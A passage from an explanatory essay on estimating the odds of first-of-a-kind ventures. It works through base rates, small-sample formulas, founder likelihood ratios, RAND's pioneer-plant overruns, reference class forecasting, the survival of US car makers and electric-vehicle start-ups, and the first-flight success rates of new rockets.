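Other counts differ too. Kerr and colleagues found that about 55% of start-ups first funded between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss and 6% returned more than five times the money invested. They also had to guess at missing outcomes, but a wide range of guesses gave similar results. *International Outcomes of Venture-funded Companies*, a paper that argues against stricter merger rules, reports that fewer than 5% of US start-ups go public and that 60% are acquired, more than twice the share in Hillenbrand and Stafford's data.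 The claim that "one in ten venture-funded companies makes it" could refer to almost any of these counts.

The base rate also depends on the deadline. Half of the companies that went public in Hillenbrand and Stafford's data did so within 4.2 years of their first funding, so the chance of going public that quickly was about 4%. SpaceX went public 24 years after its founding.

A general rate is harder to find for capital-heavy hardware companies. Kerr and colleagues explain that investors avoid some of them because there is no cheap early test. A renewable energy company, for example, has to build a large plant before anyone knows whether its technology works at a reasonable cost. Venture capitalists invested heavily in biofuels and solar power for a short time, then largely withdrew. This suggests that the odds are worse than for software, but not by how much. In narrower fields, such as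 cars or orbital launch, there are few enough companies to count one by one, but then the forecaster has to decide what to do with a very small count.

### When only a few have tried

If 15 companies have attempted something and all have failed, the observed success rate is 0%, but that doesn't mean the sixteenth has no chance. Statisticians have several ways to estimate its chance from k successes in n attempts.

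| Method | Formula | 0 successes in 15 | 1 success in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share | k/n | 0% | 6.3% |
| Laplace's rule of succession | (k + 1)/(n + 2) | 5.9% | 11.1% |
| Jeffreys estimate | (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) | 3.1% | 8.8% |
| Rule of three | 3/n, if k = 0 | At most about 20% | Does not apply |

Laplace's rule initially treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. It then gives more weight to the rates that fit the record and takes the average, which is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. The Jeffreys estimate adds half of each. It starts with more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, so a run of failures lowers the estimate faster.

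The rule of three instead gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably plausible, meaning that the run of failures would have had at least a 5% chance of happening at that rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of 15 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁵, which is 5% when p is 18.1%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit after n failures is roughly 3/n, or 20% here. The same calculation gives the 29 failures needed to cast doubt on a 10% estimate.

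Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys estimate use the same 15 failures but different starting assumptions, so their best guesses are 5.9% and 3.1% respectively. The 20% figure is a ceiling. The gap between the best guesses can determine whether a founder should start. A venture that pays 20 times the stake breaks even at a 5% chance of success, so it is worth starting at 5.9% but not at 3.1%.

Both formulas are useless when there are no past attempts to count, because they give 50%. The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. Laplace's rule gives a ten-year venture a 50% chance if the whole venture is one attempt, but a 91% chance of at least one success if each year is a separate attempt. Neither figure is credible for a company that plans to do something for the first time.

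It is better to replace the assumption of 50% with the rate from a wider class. If the wider class has a success rate r, and the forecaster treats it as worth w attempts, the estimate is

(k + w × r)/(n + w)

Laplace's rule is the case where r is 50% and w is 2. Suppose the forecaster instead sets r to 8.3%, the share of venture-funded start-ups that went public, and gives it a weight of 10. After 15 failures in the narrower field, the estimate is 0.83/25, or 3.3%. With a weight of 50 it is 6.4%. The right weight depends on how much success rates vary between fields. A weight of 10 is appropriate if they typically differ from the average by about eight percentage points, and a weight of 50 if by about four. Choosing the weight is still a judgement, but people can argue about it using evidence from other industries.

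All these formulas assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Fifteen companies that failed over several decades probably don't fit those assumptions, since the later ones had better technology and could learn from the earlier ones. Companies that all failed in one recession are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures.

### Allowing for who the founder is

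A base rate describes a typical member of the class, and a forecaster often knows something that makes a particular founder different. The simplest way to use that knowledge is to convert the probability into odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more common a fact is among ventures that succeeded than among those that failed. If half of the successes and a quarter of the failures had an experienced founder, the likelihood ratio for an experienced founder would be 2.

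Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, studied whether founders who had succeeded before were more likely to succeed again. Their data covered several thousand venture-backed companies from 1986 to 2003, according to strategy+business, and they counted a company as a success if it went public or filed to do so. Lerner (2010), in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, a summary by one of the four researchers, gives the chances of success with other factors held equal:

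| Founder's record | Chance of success | Odds | Odds relative to a first-time founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 18% | 0.22 | 1 |
| Earlier company failed | 20% | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| Earlier company succeeded | 30% | 0.43 | 1.95 |

If nearly everyone in the reference class is a first-time founder, the last column is close to the likelihood ratio. Laplace's rule gave a 5.9% chance, which is odds of 0.0625. Multiplying those odds by 1.95 for a founder with an earlier success gives a 10.9% chance. An earlier failure raises the chance only from 5.9% to 6.6%, so this study gives little support to founders who say that failure taught them how to succeed.

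Adjusting for an earlier success changes the estimate no more than the choice of formula does. Applying the same ratio to the Jeffreys estimate of 3.1% gives 5.9%, the same as the unadjusted estimate from Laplace's rule.

It is also unclear how well the ratio applies to unprecedented ventures. Gompers and colleagues found that successful founders were particularly good at choosing which industry to enter and when. They suggested that a reputation for good timing also helps, because suppliers and customers are more willing to commit to someone they expect to succeed. Musk had helped build PayPal, which went public in 2002, so he would count as a successful founder by their definition. His reputation probably helped SpaceX attract people and money, but it is less clear that a talent for timing the online payments market helps much with rockets.

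Adding more facts about the founder can make the estimate too high. Suppose that raising a lot of money early has a likelihood ratio of 2. Combining it with the ratio of 1.95 for earlier success raises an estimate of 5.9% to almost 20%. But investors may have put in the money because of that earlier success, and the calculation would then count it twice. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the facts are independent of each other among both successes and failures.

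### How first-of-a-kind plants turned out

Another approach is to ask how projects with a lot of new technology tend to turn out, whatever their industry. In the late 1970s, the US Department of Energy wanted to know what plants that turned coal or shale into fuel would cost, but hardly any existed. RAND, an American research organisation, therefore studied similar plants in the chemical, oil and minerals industries and published the results in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981).

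Thirty-four companies gave RAND confidential data on 44 plants in the United States and Canada. RAND had asked for plants that involved some new technology, and asked the companies not to choose one just because its cost or output had been far from what they expected. It compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with their final costs, after removing the effects of inflation, changes in plant size, new regulations, strikes and bad weather.

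| When the company made the estimate | Range engineers usually expected, as a share of final cost | Average estimate as a share of final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest, during research | 60–140% | 49% |
| Second | 70–130% | 62% |
| Third | 80–120% | 78% |
| Fourth | 90–110% | 83% |
| Last, with detailed engineering complete | 95–105% | 93% |

Engineers' estimates were too low on average at every stage. They had expected large errors at first, but thought the estimates would be too high as often as too low. Companies often blamed inflation, regulators or the weather, but these and other outside causes explained only about a quarter of the shortfall.

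Part of the problem was that early estimates weren't based on a specific site. Merrow and colleagues called this the "Anytown, U.S.A. syndrome", because a hypothetical site always seemed cheaper than any real one. A founder's first spreadsheet has the same weakness, since it also describes a hypothetical case.

They then fitted an equation to predict how far each estimate would fall short:

estimate ÷ final cost = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.0213I − 0.0114S + 0.00111C − dP

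- **N** is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes on technology not yet proven commercially.
- **I** is how much trouble impurities caused during development, from 0 to 5.
- **S** is the number of steps in the process.
- **C** is the percentage of three easily forgotten items (land, initial stocks and staff costs before opening) that the estimate includes.
- **P** is how poorly the company had defined the site and the engineering, from 2 to 8.
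- **d** is 0.0401 if the process has been proven at or near commercial scale and 0.0636 if it is still in research.

Two plants each have six steps, a barely defined site (P = 7) and an estimate that includes one of the three items. In the first, half of the cost is for unproven technology, the process is still in research and impurities have caused moderate trouble (I = 3). Its estimate will be about 43% of the final cost, so the plant will cost 2.3 times what the company expected. In the second, everything is proven and impurities have caused no trouble. Its estimate will be about 81% of the final cost, so the plant will cost 1.2 times what the company expected.

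An overrun like this raises the probability of success a venture needs to break even. If the payoff is 20 times the planned cost and the venture ends up costing 2.3 times the plan, that probability rises from 5% to 11.5%.

The plants also produced less than planned. Companies usually assumed that a plant would run at 85% to 95% of its design capacity. Between the seventh and twelfth months after opening, 22 of the 43 plants with data were below 85%, and about a quarter were below 50%. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, and the others 66%. Merrow and colleagues calculated that a $1.6 billion oil-shale plant would need to sell oil at just under $40 a barrel to earn a 15% return if it ran at 85% of capacity, and at over $60 if it ran at 50%.

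In their equation for output, each new step reduced output by nearly ten percentage points. The number of new steps predicted output better than their share of the cost or their share of all the steps, and adding the total number of steps did not improve the prediction. This makes sense if proven steps rarely fail and any failed step can stop the whole plant, as in a plan whose stages all have to work. It suggests that a founder should worry less about a plan's length than about how many parts of it nobody has done before.

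The equations accounted for 83% of the variation in the accuracy of cost estimates and 90% of the variation in output. But Merrow and colleagues measured this on the same plants they had used to build the equations, after trying many other variables, so the fit for new plants would almost certainly be worse. They warned readers not to treat the coefficients as exact for other projects. Horvath's *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (1983) nevertheless gave planners instructions for applying them. Every plant in the analysis was finished and opened, so a founder can use the study to estimate how badly a first-of-a-kind project may disappoint if it gets built, but not how likely it is to be built.

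### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies very large projects, turned Kahneman's outside view into a standard procedure, which he called reference class forecasting in *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006). A planner first collects similar completed projects and works out how far each one exceeded its original estimate. The planner then uses this distribution of overruns to choose how much to add to the new estimate, depending on how much risk of an overrun the sponsor will accept.

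For rail projects, adding 40% to the estimated cost gives an even chance of staying within budget, and adding 68% reduces the risk of an overrun to 10%. The method works whether past estimates were too low because planners were too hopeful or because they deliberately quoted a low price to win approval. Britain made it compulsory for government-sponsored transport projects, and Denmark soon followed.

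Later tests have been mostly favourable. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method in *Reference class forecasting* (2025). Using data on 420 public buildings in Turkey, Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that the method improved forecasts of the final cost, though regression methods did better once the design was complete. That fits the idea that the outside view helps most when few details are known. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that the method beat two standard forecasting methods for construction projects, but only if the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

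Fridgeirsson studied 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no urgent need to adopt reference class forecasting, because existing forecasts there were already fairly accurate. Themsen followed a Danish project costing billions of kroner and found that the method did not improve its estimates. The estimators' own interests also shaped how they applied the correction. Several critics add that sponsors can submit a lower figure if they know that someone will raise it later.

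Probably the most important finding for founders comes from a study by Jenkins and colleagues of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Using the method at the start would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some that turned out to be worthwhile, and it would not have improved the group's overall economic performance. Rejecting a good venture costs far more than rejecting a good dam when returns come from a few huge successes. So an investor who uses the method to reject everything with poor odds could make worse decisions, even if it improves the average forecast.

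### No class, or too many

Founders who object that no reference class includes their venture are sometimes just treating their own problem as unique, but they can be right. Flyvbjerg argued that the outside view has its greatest advantage on non-routine projects, meaning ones that the managers in a particular place or organisation had never attempted. A city building its first metro, for example, can learn from dozens of other cities. But nobody had built a fusion power plant when Brown, Lux and Cowan wrote in 2024 about how to estimate the cost of one. They recommended using projects of similar novelty and complexity from other fields, which is close to what RAND had done with chemical plants.

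Critics of the method also object that past projects show how often known kinds of trouble occur, but can't show the chance of something nobody has encountered. This seems partly right. An old overrun may well have come from a surprise, so the record does include some surprises, but it is reasonable to expect more of them in a new kind of venture.

More often, a venture belongs to several reference classes with different success rates. Narrowing the class doesn't necessarily help. In a study of 52 projects, Servranckx and colleagues found that matching on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects remained in each class.

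A forecaster can average the success rates of the reference classes a venture fits. Suppose three classes seem equally likely to be the right one, with success rates of 2%, 10% and 30%. The venture's chance of success is then their average, 14%. The 30% class contributes most of that, so adding one class with a high success rate can make a poor venture look promising. New evidence can correct this. If five close competitors fail, the 30% class becomes much less plausible, because five failures out of five had only a 17% chance under that class, compared with 90% under the 2% class. Reweighting the classes by how well they predicted the failures lowers the average to 7.7%.

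The forecaster can also give more weight to the past cases that look most similar to the new venture. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer tested a version of this in an experiment and found that it forecast better than regression models. But the method relies on someone's judgment of similarity, and founders can easily see a resemblance between their own venture and a major success such as Google.

The other reply is to forecast milestones, since parts of an unprecedented venture often have precedents. No private company had settled Mars, but people had built engines and launched new rockets before. Milestones also give a forecaster evidence long before the final result. Kerr and colleagues describe a project with a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of passing an early test. If it passes, its chance of success rises to 10%.

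In this example, passing the test multiplies the odds of success by 11, while a founder's earlier success multiplies them by 1.95. A forecaster who has to choose between studying the founder's past and waiting for the first serious technical test is usually better off waiting. But the milestones with good precedents tend to be technical. A rocket company in 2002 could find out how often new rockets had failed, but had much less evidence for estimating how many customers cheap launches would attract.

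## The record of new car makers

Hundreds of companies have tried to make cars, and historians have listed nearly all of the American ones, so a forecaster can build a base rate by counting how many succeeded. Martin Eberhard and Marc Tarpenning founded Tesla in 2003 to make electric cars, and Musk became its main investor and chairman in 2004. By then, no new American company had grown into a lasting, large-scale car maker for many decades.

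### American car makers from 1895 to 1966

The economist Steven Klepper traced 725 companies that began making cars in the United States between 1895 and 1966 in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (2001). He started from a published list of every make of car manufactured and sold to the public, then looked up who had founded each company and what they had done before.

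The number of new car makers rose every few years until it peaked at 82 in 1907. The total number of producers peaked two years later at 272, then fell to nine by 1941, although the market had grown enormously. Only 15 firms entered from 1923 to 1966. After 1930, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler together made more than 80% of the industry's cars.

A car maker could once be among the industry's leaders with very little output. Olds Motor Works was one of the nine leading producers in 1901, when it made 425 cars.

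Klepper sorted the entrants by when they started and by their background. Some were existing firms from other industries, such as carriage makers, or new firms started by the head of such a firm. Others were spinoffs, with a founder who had worked for or founded another car maker. Almost half had neither kind of experience. The table gives the number of entrants in each group and, in brackets, the estimated share still making cars after ten years.

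| Founder's background | 1895–1904 | 1905–1909 | 1910–1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing firm, or the head of one | 91 (41%) | 75 (28%) | 62 (20%) |
| Spinoff from another car maker | 16 (39%) | 47 (25%) | 82 (18%) |
| Neither | 112 (19%) | 149 (9%) | 91 (5%) |
| All entrants | 219 (30%) | 271 (17%) | 235 (13%) |

The percentages come from an equation that Klepper fitted to the yearly rate at which firms stopped making cars. For a firm that entered in 1910 or later, outside the Detroit area and without relevant experience, the rate at age t was

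exp(−1.5145 + 0.0601t)

The yearly failure rate is 22% at the start and 40% after ten years. For a similar firm that entered before 1905, it started at 19% and fell to 14%. Combining the yearly rates over ten years gives the chance of lasting that long. The figures in the table are for firms outside Detroit and assume that half of those in the first row came from carriages, bicycles or engines, the industries closest to cars, which is about the true share. The equation stops tracking a firm when another car maker buys it and doesn't count the purchase as a failure, but only about 6% of firms left that way.

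About one entrant in five lasted ten years. Founders without experience did much worse in every period, and the gap widened with time. They were about half as likely as experienced founders to last ten years if they entered early, and about a quarter as likely if they entered late.

*The capabilities of new firms* (Klepper 2002) found that new car makers whose founders had worked for the leading car makers outperformed all others, including established companies from other industries. Klepper attributed this to the unfamiliar problems of organising car production, which people could learn best inside a company that was solving them. *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (Klepper 2009) added data on starting capital and found that nine spinoffs from leading makers that began with at least $300,000 had a yearly risk of exit 87% lower than otherwise similar firms. Nine firms is a small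 group, and investors had presumably given the most money to the founders they thought best.

The base rate also depends on which list of car makers one uses. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2002), in *The Evolution of Organizational Niches*, counted 2,197 American car makers between 1885 and 1981, three times as many as Klepper. Many were small, obscure and short-lived. If none of the additional firms lasted ten years, the ten-year survival rate falls from about 20% to under 7%. Klepper's figure measures how companies do once they are selling cars to the public, so the lower rate is a better guide for a founder who has only a plan.

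### Why late entrants started behind

Klepper attributed the collapse in the number of firms to the larger gains that big companies get from research. A cheaper way to paint cars saves a few dollars on each one, so the total saving depends on how many cars the company makes. A large company can therefore afford more research than a small one, which lowers its costs further and lets it grow.

A simple version of his model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that spending r dollars on research cuts the cost of each car by a × √r, so that each extra dollar saves less than the one before. A company making Q cars gains a × √r × Q and pays r, and it does best by spending (aQ/2)². The saving per car is then a²Q/2, which is proportional to the company's size. If a² is 0.02, two companies would choose as follows:

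| Cars made | Research spending | Saving per car |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $10 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $100 |

Suppose competition now pushes the price $20 below what a car would cost a company that did no research. The small company loses $10 on each car and $15,000 in total after paying for its research. The large one earns $80 on each car and makes $300,000 after paying for research.

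In Klepper's model, rivals can copy any improvement a year later at no cost, so a company has to keep making new ones to stay ahead. Newcomers start small because fast growth is expensive. As the established firms expand, the price falls, and a newcomer needs to be better and better at research to make a profit. Eventually even the best newcomer can't make one, and entry stops. The weakest and latest entrants then leave first.

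The survival data fit this account fairly well. Firms from all three periods had similar survival rates until about age seven, when the early entrants began to pull ahead. Firms that entered before 1905 had a yearly risk of exit 76% lower at age 15, and 90% lower at age 25, than firms that entered after 1909. If a single event, such as one major invention, had caused the collapse, late entrants should have struggled most when they were young and caught up afterwards.

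Klepper's case for research as the cause is weaker, because he reached it partly by ruling out other explanations. One is that large factories make cars more cheaply. He argued that this advantage should shrink as firms grew, and he and a colleague had found that early entrants led in innovation. A forecaster can conclude that a late entrant starts behind without settling the question, but the cause matters for guessing whether a new technology would give newcomers another chance. If the advantage comes from size, an established company could spread the cost of research on electric cars over more cars than any start-up could, provided it was willing to sell them in large numbers.

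Dobrev and colleagues offer a more hopeful theory for small firms. As a few large companies fight over the middle of the market, they leave room for specialists at its edges. A few highly specialised car makers entered the United States market in the late 1970s. On this theory, a newcomer could survive by making sports cars for a few rich customers, but would have poor chances if it then tried to sell to everyone, as Tesla always planned to do.

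### Four later American attempts

Kaiser-Frazer did best of the well-known new American car makers after the Second World War. Henry Kaiser, whose shipyards had built cargo ships during the war, and Joseph Frazer, an experienced car executive, founded it in 1945. Buyers were desperate for cars, and the established makers were still selling designs from before the war. The company sold several hundred thousand cars and made a profit in 1947 and 1948. It began to lose money in 1949, once the large makers had new models, and stopped making passenger cars in the United States in 1955. It continued to make Jeeps, having bought that business in 1953.

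Preston Tucker's company built 51 cars, including the prototype, before it collapsed during a fraud investigation in 1948 and 1949. A jury acquitted Tucker in 1950, after the factory had closed. Malcolm Bricklin persuaded the Canadian province of New Brunswick to finance a sports car. His company built almost 3,000 of them before it went into receivership in 1975. John DeLorean, a former General Motors executive, got the British government to pay for much of a factory near Belfast, which produced about 9,000 cars before the company failed in 1982.

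Of the four, only Kaiser-Frazer lasted ten years or earned an annual profit, and its profits came during a shortage that was bound to end. Frazer and DeLorean had experience inside large car makers, which had helped founders before 1920 but was no longer enough to make up for starting late. Bricklin and DeLorean depended on governments that wanted jobs in poor regions, which let them start with weaker prospects than private investors might have accepted.

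### Electric-car companies since 2003

The next wave of entrants began with Tesla, and the table lists twelve of its best-known companies outside China. Nikola mainly made heavy trucks, but it also planned a pickup.

| Company | Founded | Vehicles sold | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2003 | Millions | First full-year profit in 2020; still growing in late 2026 |
| Lucid | 2007 | Tens of thousands | Selling cars at a loss in 2025, with Saudi funding |
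| Fisker Automotive | 2007 | About 2,000 | Bankrupt in 2013 |
| Coda | 2009 | About 100 | Bankrupt in 2013 |
| Rivian | 2009 | More than 150,000 | Growing but losing money in late 2026 |
| Faraday Future | 2014 | A handful | Still raising money in 2025 |
| Nikola | 2014 | A few hundred trucks | Bankrupt in February 2025 |
| Arrival | 2015 | None | Insolvent in 2024 |
| Fisker Inc. | 2016 | Several thousand | Bankrupt in 2024 |
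| Canoo | 2017 | A handful | Closed in January 2025 |
| Lordstown | 2018 | A handful | Bankrupt in 2023 |
| Slate | 2022 | None by the end of 2025 | Planned first deliveries for late 2026 |

Fisker Inc., Lordstown and Canoo failed after running short of money before they could sell vehicles in large numbers. According to Reuters' *Factbox-US EV startups under spotlight as Nikola files for bankruptcy*, Fisker lost a promised $350 million when talks with a large car maker collapsed, and Lordstown fell out with the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn over an investment of up to $170 million. Canoo couldn't get enough money from a US government loan programme. The car-history site Indie Auto calls this stage the "Valley of Death", the gap between paying to develop a product and selling it on a large scale. Lordstown left bankruptcy in 2024 as Nu Ride, so a count of surviving legal entities would include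 it even though it no longer makes pickups.

Rivian is the most interesting undecided case. It delivered 19,248 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, its best quarter so far, after deliveries of its cheaper R2 model began in June (Levin, 2026, *Rivian Just Had Its Best Quarter Ever. Thank The R2*). Its quarterly loss narrowed from a year earlier (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Rivian Q3 Net Loss Narrows As Revenue Jumps 38%*). Revenue was $2.16 billion, and gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of what it sold, was $176 million (雷, 2026, *电动汽车Rivian第三季营收22亿美元*). After development and overheads, the company still lost $907 million, or about $47,000 per vehicle delivered.

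Klepper's argument about size applies here. Tesla delivered 486,532 vehicles in the same quarter (Krivevski, 2026, *Rivian Reports Record Q3 Deliveries as R2 Drives Growth*), so it could spread the cost of a new model over 25 times as many vehicles as Rivian could. Rivian would have about $7.1 billion available, counting its credit line and a $1 billion loan expected from Volkswagen in October. It used up about $3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, the money would last about 21 months, so Rivian has to cut its losses quickly or raise more.

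China produced far more entrants. Press reports in 2019 put the number of registered electric-vehicle makers there at nearly 500, though many never had a serious product. Six of the best known started in 2014 or 2015: NIO, XPeng, Li Auto, Leapmotor, WM Motor and Hozon. Each sold thousands of cars. WM Motor sought protection from its creditors in 2023, and Hozon entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2025. Li Auto was the first of the six to earn a full-year profit, in 2023. Among slightly younger companies, Byton never sold its car to the public, and Human Horizons stopped production in 2024.

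### Three definitions of success

The success rate of these companies can be anywhere from zero to 100%, depending on the definition and the deadline.

| Definition of success | Twelve companies outside China | Six Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Sold at least one vehicle | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Sold at least 1,000 vehicles | 5 of 12 (42%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Still operating ten years after its founding | 5 of 9 (56%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
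| Earned a full-year profit by the end of 2024 | 1 of 12 (8%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Earned one within ten years of its founding | 0 of 9 (0%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

Selling one vehicle is an easy test of success. Canoo, Lordstown and Faraday Future each sold only a few, and none came close to having a viable business. Requiring 1,000 sales instead halves the success rate outside China.

The ten-year figure leaves out companies founded after 2016, which haven't had ten years yet. That includes Canoo and Lordstown, although both have already failed. Adding them would give 5 of 11 but bias the figure downward, because young companies would be counted only if they had failed, and Slate, which was still operating, would be left out.

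Ten years of survival also means less for these companies than for Klepper's, because he counted from a firm's first year of production. Lucid and Rivian were both more than ten years old when they delivered their first cars in 2021. Nikola and the Chinese company Hozon only just lasted past ten years. Counting from the first delivery, only Tesla, Fisker Automotive and Coda started early enough to judge, and only Tesla lasted ten years. That is a rate of one in three, but three companies are far too few to compare with Klepper's one in five.

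Profit is the strictest of the three tests, and Tesla passes it only if the deadline is long. It earned its first full-year profit 17 years after its founding, so a forecast in 2003 that it would do so within ten years would have been wrong. Rivian reached the same age in 2026 without a full-year profit. If Rivian and Lucid both eventually become profitable, the pass rate outside China will rise from 8% to 25%.

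Kaiser-Frazer, on the other hand, would count as a success because it made a profit for two years. A definition closer to what most people mean would require several years of profits while selling cars in large numbers. Tesla is still the only one of the twelve that qualifies.

### Tesla's chances as they looked in 2004

In 2004, an informed person could have estimated Tesla's chance of surviving separately from its chance of becoming a large, profitable car maker.

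Tesla's founders had previously made an electronic book reader, so they belonged in Klepper's group without relevant experience. For that group, the data suggest that Tesla's chance of making cars for ten years was roughly 5% if it was a late entrant to the car industry, or 19% if electric cars were a new industry and it was more like an early entrant. The large makers weren't selling many electric cars, which supported the second view. General Motors had stopped making its EV1 and was crushing many of the cars it had built. But nobody knew whether enough people would want electric cars to create a new industry, and a large maker could have returned if they did.

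The record implies a lower chance of becoming a large, profitable car maker. Klepper counted 15 entrants from 1923 to 1966, and Bricklin and DeLorean bring the total to 17. None became a lasting, large-scale producer. The small-sample formulas give the next attempt a 5.3% or 2.8% chance of success, depending on the starting assumption. Starting instead from the 8.3% of venture-funded companies that went public, and counting that rate as ten observations, gives 3.1%.

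Several facts justified a higher estimate:

- **Musk's money and record.** Applying the likelihood ratio for a founder with an earlier success raises 3.1% to 5.9%. Musk wasn't one of the original founders, but he provided most of the early money and chaired the board.
- **Better batteries.** The lithium-ion cells that laptop makers used were getting cheaper and storing more energy, which hadn't been true for earlier electric cars.
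- **Newcomers abroad.** Honda started selling cars in the 1960s, as did Hyundai, and both became very large. But Honda already made motorcycles, Hyundai belonged to a large industrial group, and both had a protected home market to begin with.

Other facts supported a lower estimate. Tesla had to develop a new kind of car as well as build a new car company, and the RAND study of pioneer plants had found that each unproven step made disappointment more likely. Tesla also planned to use the income from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars, so it had to succeed several times in a row.

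In 2004, a reasonable estimate of a new car maker's chances was perhaps 5% to 20% for making cars for ten years, and 2% to 10% for becoming a large, profitable maker. The second range is wide because it rests on only 17 attempts, all failures, over 80 years in which the industry changed a great deal. An estimate of 30% for that outcome would have been hard to defend, since at those odds 17 attempts in a row would fail only about 0.2% of the time. An estimate of one in a thousand would also have been hard to defend, because 17 failures are too few to show that the odds are anywhere near that low.

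Using the electric-car companies to judge Tesla's odds in 2004 would be circular. One of the twelve, or 8%, became a large, profitable maker, but that one was Tesla, and none of the other 11 did. The list starts in 2003 because Tesla started then, and people are interested in the later companies largely because Tesla did so well. Many of the later companies also raised money more easily because investors were looking for the next Tesla, so they are not a fair sample of the conditions Tesla faced.

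### Why missing failures matter

A list of well-known companies leaves out many that failed early, which makes the success rate look too high. Suppose the true success rate is p, everyone remembers the successes, and people remember only a share v of the failures. The rate they see is then

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × v)

If the true success rate is 3% and people remember every success but only a third of the failures, they will see a rate of 8.5%, nearly three times the true one. The overestimate is proportionally larger when successes are rare, because forgetting failures then removes a larger share of the cases.

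The list of twelve omits at least three companies. Bright Automotive, which planned an electric delivery van, closed in 2012. Aptera, the maker of a three-wheeled car, closed in 2011, though its founders later revived it. Electric Last Mile Solutions went bankrupt in 2022. Adding these three lowers the share of companies with a full-year profit from 8% to 7%. If the list is as incomplete as Klepper's is compared with that of Dobrev and colleagues, there were about 36 companies, and the share is 3%. Nobody knows the right total, partly because some founders give up before registering a company or telling a reporter about it.

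Lists can also be biased toward failure. Reuters published its factbox because Nikola had gone bankrupt, and five of the seven companies listed had gone bankrupt. The list had no entry for Tesla. Anyone who took base rates from it would put survival at 29% and profit at zero. The same problem affects what people remember. Tucker and DeLorean are famous partly because of films, while few people could name many of the other entrants since 1923, whether they failed quietly or lasted for years as small companies.

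A forecaster can reduce the problem by deciding which companies to count before looking at their outcomes, as Klepper did by taking every make on a published list. For electric cars, the rule could be to count every company that had raised $10 million to build one by a given date. The resulting rate would apply only to companies that had raised that much. Tesla would have joined the list some time after its first large funding round, which raised $7.5 million in 2004.

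## The record of new launch companies

Rocket companies are easier to count than car makers in one respect: attempts to reach orbit are hard to hide, so the list of launches is almost complete. The list of companies that gave up before launching is not. People often confuse two base rates: how often a new rocket reaches orbit on its first flight, and how often a new launch company reaches orbit and stays in business. SpaceX's first rocket failed to reach orbit on its first flight, but the company later reached orbit and stayed in business.

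### How often a first flight succeeds

SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, crashed into the Pacific in March 2006. Many people called this normal, saying that most new rockets fail the first time. Day (2006) checked that belief in *Our rockets always blow up* by listing the first orbital attempt of each rocket family since Sputnik. The list has 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures, a success rate of 52%.

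A week later, Hill (2006), in *First flight success isn’t the whole story*, objected that Day had mixed rockets designed from scratch with converted missiles. The Atlas B reached orbit on its first try, but the missile it came from had not flown successfully until its third launch. Hill marked nine of the 25 successes as descendants of earlier vehicles. Without them, 16 of 39 first flights succeeded, or 41%. That figure is rough because Hill didn't sort the failures in the same way, and some of the failed rockets also came from missiles. He also left three converted Soviet missiles (Rockot, Start-1 and Shtil) unmarked among the successes.

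The Space Review's *First flight facts* more usefully separated experienced rocket builders from newcomers. It counted only new vehicles that first flew between January 1980 and March 2002, which left out the early Space Age, when hardly anyone knew how to build a rocket. It treated a mission as a failure if the payload ended up in the wrong orbit, so some rockets counted as failures did reach space.

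| Flight of a new rocket | Failure rate, newcomers | Failure rate, experienced builders |
|---|---|---|
| First | 73% | 33% |
| Second | 57% | 38% |
| Third | 33% | Not given |

The percentages come from only 29 first flights, 14 of which failed. They work out at eight failures in 11 for newcomers and six in 18 for experienced builders. Only seven of the 11 newcomers seem to have flown a second time, so the improvement by the third flight comes partly from weak organisations dropping out, as the article acknowledged. Even so, newcomers' first flights failed about 12 times as often as launches overall, which had a 6% failure rate.

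Later counts have found broadly similar failure rates. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* found that half of all new rocket designs since 1990 had failed on their first flight, but only three of the ten that first flew after 2000. It interpreted this as a sign that new rockets were becoming more reliable. Ten flights are too few to show that, since there would be three or fewer failures 17% of the time even if the true rate were still 50%. *Small Launchers* (Kulu, 2025) still puts the failure rate at roughly half.

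The 2026 debuts went better, with at least six of eight new designs reaching orbit on their first flight, but five of the six came from organisations that had already launched other rockets. SpaceX also had experience by 2010, having launched Falcon 1 five times before its much larger Falcon 9 reached orbit on its first flight. Musk had given that flight about a 75% chance of success, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *All Eyes on Falcon 9*.

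The success rate for newcomers has hardly changed. Nineteen private companies made their first attempt at orbit between 2006 and 2026, and six succeeded. That is 32%, compared with 27% in the older data.

Regulators also need this number, because a failing rocket can hurt people on the ground. In 2000 the FAA, the US agency that licenses launches, proposed assuming a 31% chance of failure for each of a rocket's first 15 flights, but it later abandoned the idea as too rigid. That figure is less than half the failure rate of a new company's first flight, and probably too high for its fifteenth. For rockets with fewer than two flights, *Probability of failure analysis*, the current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an estimate that accounts for all previous flights of vehicles from "similar circumstances". The rule therefore requires a new launch company to use a reference class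 but doesn't specify which one.

### Private attempts before SpaceX

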